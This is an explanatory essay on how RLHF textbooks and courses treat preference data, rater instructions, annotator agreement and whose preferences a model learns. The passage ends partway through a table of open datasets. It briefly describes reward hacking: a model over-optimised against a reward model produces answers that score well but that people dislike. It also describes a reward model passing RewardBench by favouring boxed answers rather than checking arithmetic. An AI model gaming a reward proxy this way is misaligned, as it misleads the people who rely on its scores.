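# How RLHF teaching materials cover preference data, annotator disagreement and whose preferences a model learns

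## How human judgments become training data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems on people's judgments of which output is better. Developers use it mainly on large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and mainly for goals that nobody can put into a formula, such as making replies tactful, clear or suitably cautious. Most people who see two replies side by side can still say which one they prefer. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) credits Paul Christiano and colleagues with popularising the standard method in 2017. Early work dealt with simulated robots and Atari games. Researchers later applied the method to language models, and it became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022.

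Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats RLHF as one part of post-training, which turns a model of raw internet text into a useful assistant. Post-training also includes training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. RLHF mostly teaches the model style, along with other preferences that are hard to quantify.

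Books, courses, lectures, tutorials and explainers that teach RLHF (guides, for short) mostly teach the algorithms. They differ in how much space they give to preference data. These data are records of which answer somebody judged better, and they are produced before any training starts.

### One prompt, followed through

In a prompt from Lambert's book, a user has to give a presentation tomorrow and is panicking. The language model can already answer questions because its developers have fine-tuned it on examples. It generates two replies, which differ because it selects words partly at random. One might be blunt and advise the user to practise the slides, sleep and stop overthinking. The other might acknowledge the stress first, then suggest doing one run-through and picking the one or two points that matter most.

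A rater, called a labeler or annotator in many sources, is a person who makes such judgments. The rater reads both replies and picks the warmer one, which produces one comparison. The rater works from labeler instructions, a document that explains what counts as a better answer and how to settle hard cases.

Telling a good reply from a bad one is easier than writing a good one, so it is more practical to ask people to choose between replies than to write them. Collecting choices also scales well, because ranking several replies produces a comparison for every pair. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that set the standard RLHF method, raters ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt. Four replies yield 6 comparisons, and nine yield 36.

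Some rating forms also record how strongly the rater prefers one answer. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, gives the example of an early project with an eight-point scale, which ran from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. The developers still reduced each judgment to a plain win or loss before training. What remains of the presentation example is a row in a table:

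| Prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| I have to give a presentation tomorrow and I'm panicking | The warm reply | The blunt reply |

The label "chosen" means only that the annotator preferred that reply to the other one. If both replies to a factual question are wrong, one of them will still be labeled "chosen".

### From choices to a score

The next step is to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers usually make one by taking a language model and adding a small final layer that outputs a score in place of the next word. The difficulty is that raters supplied choices and the reward model has to produce scores. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons, connects the two. Write s(A) and s(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and d for the gap s(A) − s(B). Then

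P(a rater prefers A to B) = e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + e^s(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability rises towards 1 as the gap between the scores widens. Only the gap matters, so scores of 5.0 and 3.9 give the same probability as scores of 0.6 and −0.5.

Now suppose that 75 out of 100 judgments favour answer A. Fitting means choosing scores that make the recorded judgments as probable as possible, and for this pair that happens when the formula returns exactly 0.75. Odds of 75 to 25 are 3 to 1, so e^d = 3 and d = ln 3, or about 1.10. Ouyang and colleagues put the general rule compactly: the difference between two scores is the log odds that a rater will prefer one answer to the other. (The same 1.10 fits a group in which everyone wavers and a group that splits three to one.)

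A pair rarely gets as many as a hundred judgments. If it has only one, fitting that pair alone would increase the gap d without limit, because a larger d always makes the recorded win more probable. The reward model avoids this only because the same parameters have to fit every pair, so judgments of similar answers limit each other's effect. Lambert notes that developers also usually make only one pass through the data to keep the model from overfitting, which here means memorising individual rows.

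Reinforcement learning comes next. The language model answers a new prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts at this stage, none with human labels, so raters' preferences reach the language model only through the score. Because the score is a stand-in for human approval, training too hard for a high score can produce answers that score well but that people would dislike. To limit this, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty that grows as the model's output diverges from the starting model's. Developers can then collect comparisons of the improved model's answers and repeat the cycle.

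### The same table without a reward model

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Lambert says it uses "literally the same data".

The trick is to let the language model supply its own score. Take the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, divide it by the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives to the same answer, take the logarithm, and multiply by a constant β:

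s(answer) = β × ln(probability under the new model / probability under the starting model).

Putting these scores into the Bradley–Terry formula gives an objective that ordinary training can optimize directly. In the panicking presenter example, each update widens the gap between the warm reply and the blunt one, relative to the starting model. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. Training doesn't require sampling or scoring new answers.

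Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation page for a widely used training library, shows that the method needs only a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer in each row of data. In the page's toy example, the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen ending is "blue" and the rejected one is "green". The quick-start script is a few lines long and loads a ready-made version of UltraFeedback, a public dataset whose judgments came from an AI model.

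### What the table leaves out

None of the three columns identifies the rater. A rater who dislikes being soothed might well have chosen the blunt reply to the panicking presenter, and the row would then have trained the model in the opposite direction.

The instructions to raters are missing too, and they can reverse a label. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to prioritize helpfulness to the user when judging answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. If a user requested something dangerous and one reply complied while another declined, the same rater could prefer the compliant reply under the training instructions and the refusal under the evaluation instructions.

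Combining several raters' judgments of the same pair into one label is called aggregation, and the simplest method is a majority vote. A five-to-none vote, a three-to-two vote and a single rater's choice all produce identical rows, so the table doesn't show how many people judged the pair or whether any of them disagreed.

A dataset's publisher can add columns for all this, and some files have more than three, but standard training code does not use the extra columns. Hugging Face's example script for converting a set of programming comparisons into the required format drops the ID column, which is the easiest way to trace a row back to its origin.

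The usual mathematics of RLHF also leaves out who made each judgment. Casper and colleagues explain that the formal framework assumes one human whose wishes fit one reward function, and they warn that it departs from reality in several ways. Data from a single human would not need a column identifying the rater. Casper and colleagues also treat selecting the raters and wording their instructions as separate choices, both of which someone makes before the first row of data exists.

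### Where judgments come from

The "chosen" label can have any of six sources, and a single dataset may mix several of them.

- Contractors work for the developer over weeks or months, often through a data vendor. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 through the freelancing site Upwork and the vendor Scale AI, after a screening test, and answered their questions in a shared chat room.
- Crowdworkers pick up small paid tasks on an online platform, usually with less training and less contact with the developer.
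- Experts judge answers that a layperson cannot check, for example in mathematics or programming. Lambert reports that developers have to book such work weeks ahead.
- Product users judge in passing. A chatbot may show two replies and ask which is better, or offer a thumbs up and a thumbs down. A thumb rates one answer and makes no comparison, so it calls for a different training method or some further processing.
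- AI models can stand in for raters, which is known as AI feedback. Lambert puts the price at less than a cent per judgment, against a dollar or more for a person's. The developer may give the AI judge a constitution or model specification, a written statement of how a model should behave.
- Automatic checks need no judge at all. If a prompt asks for a poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g, a program can put a poem that complies under "chosen" and one that doesn't under "rejected".

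Researchers call a preference dataset synthetic when an AI model or an automatic check decides the comparisons. The three columns look the same whether the labels come from paid raters, a model or a check. Without a rater column, readers can't see who gave a paid rater's label or what instructions the employer set, nor can they see who decided what an automatic check should test.

### Measuring how far raters agree

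When at least two raters judge the same pairs, developers can measure inter-annotator agreement, which is how often the raters give the same judgment. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of pairs on which the raters agree. If two raters pick the same answer on 70 of 100 pairs, their raw agreement is 70%.

That figure sounds better than it is, because two people who flipped coins would agree on about half the pairs. Jacob Cohen, a statistician, made this point around 1960. As McHugh recounts in the journal *Biochemia Medica*, Cohen argued that raters who are merely guessing will still coincide some of the time, and that a measure of reliability should allow for it. The result was Cohen's kappa. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, give the formula as

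κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe),

where Po is the agreement observed and Pe the agreement to expect by chance. The numerator is how far the raters got beyond chance, and the denominator is how far they could have got. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and raters who agree less often than chance get a negative value.

Suppose each of the two raters picks the left-hand answer half the time. By chance, they would both pick left on a quarter of the pairs and both pick right on another quarter, so Pe is 0.5. Kappa is then (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, which means the raters achieved 40% of the possible agreement beyond chance.

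If both raters pick the left-hand answer 80% of the time, perhaps because they favour whatever they read first, they would agree by chance on 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of pairs. The same raw agreement of 70% then gives a kappa of about 0.06, hardly better than guessing. A raw percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often each rater chose each side.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between only two raters, while Fleiss' kappa handles larger groups. Both need more than one judgment of the same item, so a table with only a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer isn't enough to calculate either. Neither measure shows why two raters disagree, which may be because one was careless or because they want different things from a chatbot.

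### Four views of what to teach

A guide to RLHF can begin with the raters and their instructions, or it can begin by loading a finished dataset. Starting with the dataset may hide the question of whose preferences the model learns. Whether it does depends partly on two factual questions: whether disagreement between raters is noise or information, and whether different raters would have produced a different model. There are four main views of what guides should teach.

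- Starting from a finished dataset is reasonable, because the algorithms run the same way whoever did the judging, and a beginner can learn them without hiring anyone.
- Collecting judgments is a skill in its own right, and guides should teach how to write instructions, train raters and check their work.
- AI models now make so many of the judgments that guides should concentrate on choosing, instructing and checking an AI judge.
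- Guides should teach whose preferences count and how to combine the judgments of people who disagree, as Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), a textbook with a chapter on each, sets out to do.

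## What current guides say about the data

Even guides that take preference data seriously differ a good deal in what they teach about it. The table below compares five of them on six topics: raters' instructions, raters' expertise, inter-annotator agreement, synthetic datasets, AI feedback, and whose preferences the model learns.

Two of the five are Lambert's textbook and Stanford's. Two more are lectures from the course that accompanies Lambert's book. *Lecture 7* covers synthetic data and AI feedback, and *Lecture 8* covers preferences and the people who supply them. The fifth is Stanford's *CS329H Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a graduate course that ran from September to December 2026.

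This comparison favours recent guides that are free to read online and give some space to preference data, so it probably overstates how well teaching materials cover the data on average. All five guides come from just two teams.

A topic is "mentioned" if it comes up without much teaching, "explained" if a reader learns how it works or why it matters, and "practised" if there is an exercise on it.

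| Guide | Labeler instructions | Rater expertise | Agreement | Synthetic datasets | AI feedback | Whose preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert, textbook | mentioned | mentioned | mentioned | practised | explained | mentioned |
| Lambert, *Lecture 7* | absent | absent | absent | explained | explained | absent |
| Lambert, *Lecture 8* | explained | mentioned | mentioned | explained | mentioned | mentioned |
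| Stanford, textbook | absent | explained | absent | absent | mentioned | practised |
| Stanford, CS329H | absent | absent | mentioned | absent | mentioned | explained |

The ratings for Stanford's textbook are based on its chapter summaries, its material on whose preferences count, and its conclusion. The ratings for the course are based on its published schedule, where a topic counts as mentioned if it appears in a session title and as explained if it has a whole session. Lecturers cover more than their schedules list, so the bottom row may understate what the course covers.

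### Lambert's textbook and lectures

Lambert cares about where preference data come from, but he starts by assuming the data exist and teaches the main algorithms that use them first. Of his textbook's 17 chapters, chapter 5 covers reward models, chapter 6 reinforcement learning and chapter 8 DPO. Preference data don't get their own chapter until chapter 11. The lectures follow a similar order, with reward models in the second and preference data in the eighth.

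Lambert's book spends 45 pages on reinforcement learning, 13 on preference data and 6 on what a preference is. Page counts partly reflect difficulty, and Lambert calls reinforcement learning the most complex subject in RLHF, but also says that the data do most to determine whether it succeeds.

Chapter 10, on the nature of preferences, is the most philosophical part of the book. A reward model compresses everything a rater cares about into one number. The usual justification is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, which shows that a single scale of utility can represent a person's preferences if they obey a few axioms. One of these, transitivity, requires that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. In the eighth lecture, Lambert says that essentially none of the conditions holds in RLHF, because preferences drift while people are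 labeling, depend on how the choice is framed, and can be circular when the options are complex.

The same chapter lists several ways practice departs from theory. One is the "relatively low accuracy across respondents in RLHF training data", which Lambert says may hide differences between users. This is the closest the chapter comes to discussing inter-annotator agreement, and it gives no figure.

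Chapter 11 explains how to get the data, largely from the buyer's side. Vendors have a limited supply of raters and favour customers with large budgets or famous names. Some have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Lambert describes a small contract as costing about $500,000 and running for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The buyer uses the early batches to narrow down what it wants, and usually throws out more of them than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week the data should visibly improve the model, though it may not if the team is doing this for the first time.

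Lambert's chapter has useful material that is hard to find elsewhere. Lambert calls data collection one of the most opaque parts of RLHF and evidently knows this from experience. In the eighth lecture, Lambert describes how a team at Hugging Face commissioned human-written data in the same way as the big labs. But the chapter covers what a batch of data costs and when it arrives in much more detail than what happens when a rater is unsure which of two answers is better.

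The chapter does cover the form on which raters record their choices. Developers have to decide whether raters score each answer or compare two, how many points the scale has, and whether to allow ties. An eight-point scale forces the rater to lean one way, while a five-point scale has a middle option for answers that are about equally good. Prompted by the AI researcher John Schulman, Lambert also asks who should judge the answers in a conversation. If the person who wrote the prompt also picks the better answer, the data may reward flattery. Using a different person avoids that problem but makes long conversations impractical, because somebody has to choose a reply before the conversation can continue.

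#### Instructions for people and for machines

Chapter 11 covers labeler instructions in three sentences, which mention that buyer and vendor agree on detailed documents covering corner cases and priorities, and link to the instructions OpenAI released for InstructGPT, the model that Ouyang and colleagues trained. The eighth lecture has a whole slide on these instructions. In it, Lambert says that people outside a lab normally never see such documents, and calls the InstructGPT one the spec that "actually shapes the labels". OpenAI later deleted its copy, but Lambert recovered the file and offers it for download.

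The textbook prints instructions for AI judges, but only gives a reference for instructions written for people. Chapter 5 reprints a complete judging prompt from MT-Bench, a test for chatbots. The prompt tells the AI judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and not to let the order or length of the answers influence it. Chapter 12 adds a rubric, a checklist for scoring answers to one particular request, in this case for obscure artifacts to put in a museum exhibit.

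The MT-Bench prompt can be read in a minute, and a reader might object, for instance, that creativity shouldn't count when judging medical answers. Readers who haven't seen the instructions given to human raters can't examine them in the same way, so they have less basis for judging whose preferences a model learns.

#### Disagreement as an open question

Chapters 10 and 11 do not explain Cohen's kappa or any other measure of agreement, and neither does the discussion of AI feedback in chapter 12. Disagreement appears in a list of open questions at the end of chapter 11, where Lambert asks whether developers treat it "as a source of noise, or a signal". In the same list, he asks how many people it takes to represent a population, whether a lack of diversity among raters has measurable effects on the model, and whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values. A single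 bullet point in the eighth lecture covers both who does the labeling and whether disagreement is noise or signal.

These are good questions, but the chapters leave out tools a reader would need to start answering them. For example, they don't explain how to work out whether two raters who labeled the same comparisons agreed more than chance would predict.

Chapter 12 also leans towards one of the answers. Its rule of thumb, which Lambert calls colloquial in the seventh lecture, is that human data are high in noise and low in bias, while AI-made preference data are low in noise and high in bias. Noise here means random error, which shrinks as more judgments are averaged. But if raters disagree because they want different things from a chatbot, averaging will only settle the disagreement in favour of the larger group. The rule is therefore hard to apply until someone answers the question that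 chapter 11 leaves open.

#### What readers get to do

The reader carries out parts of the process directly in the exercises. In chapter 5, the reader trains a reward model on UltraFeedback and watches whether the gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers grows. In chapter 8, the reader runs DPO on 1,000 examples from the same dataset. In a later exercise, the reader keeps the training objective fixed and changes the number of examples, their maximum length, or the dataset itself. Lambert expects these changes to matter more than switching between similar algorithms, and wants readers to see this for themselves.

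The chapters on preferences and preference data have no suggested experiments. Those in chapter 12 are about distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. So the exercises teach that data matter, using data judged by an AI model. They vary how much data the model is trained on, but not who judged it or under what instructions.

The eighth lecture briefly puts its audience in a rater's position. It opens with a slide that shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one by GPT-4o, with the question of which is better but no criteria for deciding.

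#### Synthetic data and the missing judge

The textbook gives more practical advice on synthetic datasets than on any other topic. Lambert recommends that beginners try AI feedback first and thinks that larger projects will probably add human judgments later. The book also describes how the methods for building these datasets have changed. For UltraFeedback, an AI model rated several answers to each prompt, and the builders paired the best-rated answer with a randomly selected lower-rated one. For Tülu 3, a set of models and data from 2024, the builders also included answers from the model they were about to train, so that the comparisons would cover text it was likely to write.

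The recipe for two open models released in 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, takes its chosen answers from a version of Alibaba's Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters and its rejected answers from a version with 0.6 billion. The idea is that a clear difference in quality between the two answers matters more than which models wrote them. The label records only which model wrote each answer, so no human or AI has to compare the two.

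It isn't obvious whose preferences a model learns from such a table. Most directly, it learns to write like the larger Qwen model and unlike the smaller one. Any human judgments that shaped the larger model affect the new one only indirectly, and the new dataset contains no record of them.

Most of Lambert's discussion of whose preferences count is in the eighth lecture. One slide presents Arrow's impossibility theorem, under which no voting rule can combine individual preferences into a collective one while meeting a few basic conditions of fairness. The next slide is an aside on social choice, the field that studies such problems. On that slide, Lambert asks whose preferences count and how to combine the preferences of labelers who disagree, and refers students to a 2024 position paper by Conitzer, Lambert and colleagues. Lambert calls the subject one of the "rabbit holes I used to spend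 more time in".

On a later slide, Lambert points out that outsiders cannot check whether a finished model reflects the instructions its raters received, because companies keep their RLHF work closed. OpenAI has published a description of how its models should behave, but Lambert notes that the link from data to behaviour remains largely unaudited. The textbook connects AI feedback to public opinion only once, in a list of further reading, where Lambert mentions that Anthropic has trained models on principles written by outside groups.

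### Stanford's textbook and course

Stanford's textbook approaches the subject through economics and statistics. Chapter 1 introduces mathematical models of choice, and chapter 2 shows how to fit them to data. Chapter 3 covers selecting which comparisons to collect, chapter 4 covers making decisions with what has been learned, and chapter 5 covers aggregation. Chapter 6, "Whose?", argues that technical choices throughout this process also decide whose preferences matter.

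Not every reader is supposed to get that far. Stanford suggests four routes through the book:

| Reader | Suggested chapters |
|---|---|
| Practitioners, and courses in applied AI | 1, 2 and 4 |
| People who know the economics of choice | 1 (skimmed), 2 and 4 |
| People with a deep background in machine learning | 2 to 4 |
| People interested in society and theory | 1, 5 and 6 |

None of the four routes covers both how to fit a reward model and whose preferences to fit. Three leave out "Whose?" and aggregation, the chapter on how to combine people's answers. Practitioners, the people most likely to train a model that others will use, also skip chapter 3, on what to ask people. The society route covers aggregation and "Whose?" but omits chapter 2, the main account of how a model is fitted to comparisons.

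The notes for instructors, by contrast, mark only two parts of the book as optional, the sections on alternatives to the Bradley–Terry model and some background on reinforcement learning, and list everything else as core. For a ten-week class that covers the whole book, they allot one week each to chapters 5 and 6. The shorter routes may simply be meant to save busy readers time, since any shortcut has to leave something out. Still, a practitioner who follows the advice will miss the two chapters that deal most directly with disagreement.

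Chapter 1 does warn such a reader about an assumption behind the Bradley–Terry model called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that the odds of choosing one option over another should not change when a third becomes available. Groups of people with different tastes break this rule. In the example of the panicking presenter, suppose half the raters want the warm reply and half want the blunt one, so each wins 50% of the time. If a second, almost identical warm reply is added, raters who like bluntness still choose the blunt reply, which keeps its 50%, while the two warm replies get about 25% each. The odds of choosing the original warm reply over the blunt one fall from 1:1 to 1:2. Under the assumption, they would have stayed at 1:1, and each reply would have won a third of the time.

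The assumption fails here because there are two groups. It would be reasonable for a single group of people with similar tastes whose choices varied somewhat at random. This limitation is a central theme of the Stanford book's first chapter, so practitioners learn that mixed populations cause problems for the standard formula. The book explains what to do about these problems later, mostly in chapters that the route for practitioners leaves out.

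The teaching resources become sparser at the same point. Stanford's *Teaching Materials* lists slides for all six chapters but separate problem sets for only the first four, although every chapter also has its own exercises. For the sixth chapter, Stanford's *Whose?* sets out two 50-minute lectures and a 50-minute discussion in which students spend half an hour designing a system for matching papers to reviewers. The chapter also includes code that simulates three ways of deciding whom to ask for data. This is the only practice in the five guides on whose preferences count.

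Little of it concerns chatbots, however. The running example is an AI assistant for peer review at a conference with 10,000 papers and 5,000 reviewers. It works well for teaching about rater differences because reviewers vary in seniority, workload and native language, and a long review may reflect either expertise or spare time. That is why the table lists the textbook as explaining rater expertise. The textbook mentions people who rate chatbot answers for a living only in passing, and the Stanford slides for the chapter don't cover labeler instructions or AI judges. Readers have to work out how the lessons apply to a contractor comparing replies under a company's rules.

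The *Conclusion* chapter of Stanford's textbook treats the differing wishes of groups within a population as legitimate, and describes them as "signal to be respected" rather than noise. The chapter mentions Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training with written principles and AI feedback, only among the open challenges.

#### The course covers more than the shortcut

Stanford's autumn 2026 course left less room for the shortcut. It scheduled 18 sessions of 80 minutes, with session 16 on social choice, including Arrow's theorem, and session 17 on fairness. Attendance was compulsory from mid-October to the end of November, a period that included both sessions, and anything covered in class could appear in the exams. Students could also choose differences in preferences, or ways of aggregating them, for the project, which counted for half their grade.

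A single session covered RLHF along with DPO, prompting, AI feedback and systems built from several models. The next session was about personalization, in which a reward model learns an individual user's tastes, so students learned about an alternative to a single score for everybody right after the standard method. Session 14 included reliability, which in psychometrics means how consistent a set of measurements is. Agreement between raters would fit under that heading, although the schedule does not list it.

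### Annotation courses, general courses and tutorials

Inter-annotator agreement has long been a standard check in annotation, the labeling of data by hand. *COSI 230B 2025 Lecture 16 Supervision Engineering* (2025), from an annotation course at Brandeis University, contrasts practice before and after large language models. According to the lecture, annotators used to be domain experts or crowdworkers, and their agreement was the sign of quality, while low agreement was a sign of failure. Now the annotators are contractors, users and other models, and quality is judged by the reward model's accuracy and users' satisfaction. The lecture adds that fundamentals such as writing rubrics and controlling quality still apply.

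Developers may well now use reward model accuracy in place of annotator agreement, but accuracy doesn't show how much raters disagree. Developers measure it by checking how often the model gives the higher score to the answer a rater chose. Suppose raters split 75 to 25 on every pair, and each row records one rater's choice. A reward model that always sides with the majority will match 75% of the rows, and no reward model can do better. But a mediocre reward model might also score 75% when the raters are unanimous. To distinguish these cases, developers would need to have several people judge the same pairs.

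General courses on language models have less time for these topics. Stanford's CS336, on building language models from scratch, devoted 14 of the 66 slides in its 2025 RLHF lecture to the data, a fair share given that the lecture also has to teach the algorithms. Berkeley's CS288 had one slide in 2026 on whom InstructGPT is aligned to.

Tutorials for programmers can omit the raters, as Hugging Face's quick-start script for DPO does. A 2022 Hugging Face explainer, co-written by Lambert, gave disagreement between annotators one sentence and treated it as variance in the training data. By 2026, Lambert's textbook presented disagreement as an open question, while Stanford's textbook called differences in preference a signal. When two raters disagree, the explainer would lead students to collect more labels, Lambert's textbook would lead them to keep an open mind, and Stanford's would lead them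 to find out what each rater wants.

### Why agreement is the weakest column

None of the five guides in the table explains how to measure agreement between annotators, although the statistics are old and simpler than the mathematics of reinforcement learning. One likely reason is the choice of practice data. Learners need a dataset that downloads in minutes and works with standard training code, and UltraFeedback does both. It has no human raters whose judgments could be compared, so lecturers who build an exercise on it have no occasion to introduce agreement statistics such as kappa.

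Realistic human data are also scarce. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them. The largest recent human datasets released for models are NVIDIA's HelpSteer collections. Vendors' standard contracts often forbid buyers to publish the data they buy, and companies rarely release their instructions to labelers. Lecturers would have trouble finding a public example that lets them trace a comparison from the instructions, through several raters, to a finished model.

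The two textbooks also cover different parts of the subject. Lambert's explains well how companies buy human judgments and how AI models replace them, but it addresses whose preferences count mostly in open questions and asides. Stanford's gives that question a chapter, but it uses peer reviewers as the example and covers only briefly the contractors and AI judges who produce the data for chatbots. A student who read both books in full could learn both parts, but one who read Lambert's for the practical side and followed Stanford's route for practitioners would miss most of the material on whose preferences count.

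## The case for starting from a finished dataset

Guides that begin by loading a finished dataset seldom defend the choice, so readers have to assemble the best case for it themselves. Lambert and his co-authors have written about the cost of human data, the secrecy around it and the automatic checks that can replace it, though mostly to explain what development teams do. Three other reasons are implicit in common teaching practice: training code runs on any set of comparisons, a fixed dataset makes exercises repeatable, and courses are short.

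### The same loss for every table

Training adjusts a reward model to reduce its loss, which measures how badly its scores fit the recorded choices. In the Bradley–Terry model, the loss for each comparison depends only on the gap between the two responses' scores, so the calculation is the same whether contractors, an AI model or a simple program made the choices. A student who has trained a reward model on UltraFeedback can train one on a company's private comparisons with almost the same code. On this view, a course on RLHF algorithms can leave out the raters, just as a course on regression can leave out how to run a survey.

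This is right about the computation, provided the data really are comparisons. Some raters score each answer separately, and developers can train a reward model to predict those ratings directly. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues wanted to know which approach works better, but the two need different data formats, and no public dataset allowed a fair test. They therefore had to collect comparisons for HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset that until then had only ratings.

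Even with identical code, however, the meaning of the scores depends on the judge, because the gap between two scores is the log odds that the judge will prefer one answer to the other. After training on HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's latest collection, the gap estimates how likely NVIDIA's contractors are to prefer an answer when following the company's instructions. After training on pairs made with the Olmo 3 recipe, it estimates how likely an answer is to have come from the larger Qwen model.

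Scores for different prompts are not even comparable with one another, as Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, point out. Write s(x, A) for the score of answer A to prompt x, and add any quantity f(x) that depends only on the prompt. The gap stays the same:

[s(x, A) + f(x)] − [s(x, B) + f(x)] = s(x, A) − s(x, B).

The loss stays the same too, so the comparisons cannot determine f(x). If an answer to one prompt scores 5 and an answer to another prompt scores 2, raters wouldn't necessarily think the first answer is better.

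A reward model can also fit the preference data well without learning what the judges cared about. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a flaw in RewardBench, a popular test of whether reward models score the chosen answer above the rejected one. In its mathematics questions, the chosen solutions put the final result in a box, while the rejected ones put it under a heading. A reward model that scored boxed results higher could pass without checking any arithmetic.

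The comparison with regression therefore supports leaving out only how the data was collected. A good regression course still explains what the columns measure, and a guide to RLHF could similarly include a few sentences on who or what chose between the answers and under what instructions.

### Repeatable exercises, small budgets and short courses

With a fixed dataset, thirty students can run the same exercise and compare their results with the lecturer's. If one student's reward model performs badly, the cause is probably the code or the settings. If each student had collected their own labels, the cause could just as easily be careless raters or an odd choice of prompts. Fixed data also allow a fair comparison of two algorithms, since nothing else changes between runs.

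Repeatability is perhaps the best teaching reason for starting from a finished dataset, but it isn't a reason to leave out information about raters. A file with several votes per pair and an ID for each rater is just as repeatable as one with only a chosen and a rejected answer.

A finished dataset also becomes outdated. Lambert explains that developers want comparisons of answers from the model they are training, as with Tülu 3, or from a closely related one. The answers in HelpSteer3 come from 17 models that were popular in August 2024. A student who trains a newer model on this dataset learns the algorithm but doesn't see one of the main reasons developers keep buying new judgments.

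Guide authors have themselves argued for using a finished dataset because of cost. Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, the 2022 explainer that Lambert co-wrote, estimates that a typical reward model uses about 50,000 labeled samples, which academic labs probably couldn't afford to collect. Lambert now quotes a price of a dollar or more per judgment, so that data would cost at least $50,000. The explainer directs readers to a dataset from Anthropic, which was then the only large one for a general language model.

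Those figures rule out collecting a full training set for a class, but not running a small exercise. For PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024) paid participants £9 an hour. The task took 70 minutes on average, so each participant earned about £10.50 and scored about 46 replies. At that rate, 20 participants would cost £210, before any platform fees, and produce roughly 900 scores. Students could also judge a few dozen pairs themselves for free. Neither exercise would yield enough data for a useful reward model, but both could show students where people disagree.

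Time is a more serious constraint. Data collection for PRISM took a month, and a lecturer who has one session for the whole of RLHF can't spare even a week. Reading about how a dataset was collected takes much less time. HelpSteer3's instructions require raters to skip any prompt that asks for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, and one of the examples is a user who asks what to do about feeling depressed or suicidal. Students can read that rule in a minute and see that a reward model trained on the dataset should have had no human judgments of replies to such questions.

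### When a program can supply the label

In mathematics and programming, a lecturer may not need raters, because an automatic check can identify correct solutions. Automatic checks also work for simple instructions, such as starting every sentence with the letter g. A developer generates one answer with the instruction in the prompt and another without it, then uses a few lines of code to confirm which answer follows the instruction. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, the slides for the eighth lecture, Lambert adds that in such narrow domains these pairs can work better than judgments of quality.

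This is a sound reason to leave raters out of a lesson on tasks with checkable answers, because nobody needs to know a rater's background to check a sum. But it doesn't apply to most uses of RLHF. As Wang, Zeng and colleagues note, no program can reliably check whether a story is engaging, because that depends on things like its plot, pace and creativity.

Even in programming, a check may cover only part of what people want. For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's vendor required raters of code to have worked in software engineering, and raters were instructed to consider whether the code had enough comments and followed established style. In one example from NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3*, the page that documents the data, a user asks for one "less than or equal to" sign to be changed to a "less than" sign. One reply gives the complete corrected program and the other only the changed line. All three raters preferred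 the complete program by the same margin, although one of them called the short reply technically correct. A test that looked only for the right sign would have passed both replies, and an experienced programmer might well have preferred the single line.

### The argument from secrecy

A defender of finished datasets can also argue that nobody outside the leading labs knows enough about their raters to teach the subject properly. Meta disclosed little about its preference data for Llama 2 except that it had more than a million comparisons. For Llama 3, it reported 10 million samples, but that figure included fine-tuning data. Wang, Dong and colleagues cite both as examples of how little developers reveal. Lambert says outsiders also don't know how the developers of the latest models balance human and AI judgments.

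Labs keep their annotator instructions private, and many contracts bar release of the data, so a lecturer who wanted to describe current practice would have to rely on hearsay or on old documents such as the InstructGPT instructions. The algorithms, by contrast, are public, and students can test them. Lambert also observes that many new teams avoid human data because of the cost and secrecy, and start with AI feedback or a ready-made reward model. A class that begins with UltraFeedback may therefore be closer to a beginner's first job than a class about managing raters.

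Lambert's textbook says that no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, but the lecture says that "very few" do and names the HelpSteer datasets as the best examples. Which is right depends partly on what counts as fully open. NVIDIA has published the instructions for HelpSteer2 and a detailed account of how it collected the data, but the dataset leaves out about half of the annotations.

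Secrecy at the leading labs limits what a guide can teach about those labs, but a guide can still teach with the human data that other researchers, and NVIDIA itself, have released.

### What the open datasets include

Lecturers can use six public datasets. Three are NVIDIA's HelpSteer (2023), HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. MultiPref has four judgments of every pair of responses. PRISM records each participant's background and opinions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces the sixth, Community Alignment, which was built at Meta to capture a wider range of preferences.

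| Dataset | Who judged | Number of judgments | Individual votes | Rater details | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | About 200 US contractors | One rater per reply | Only one vote exists | Group description | Released |
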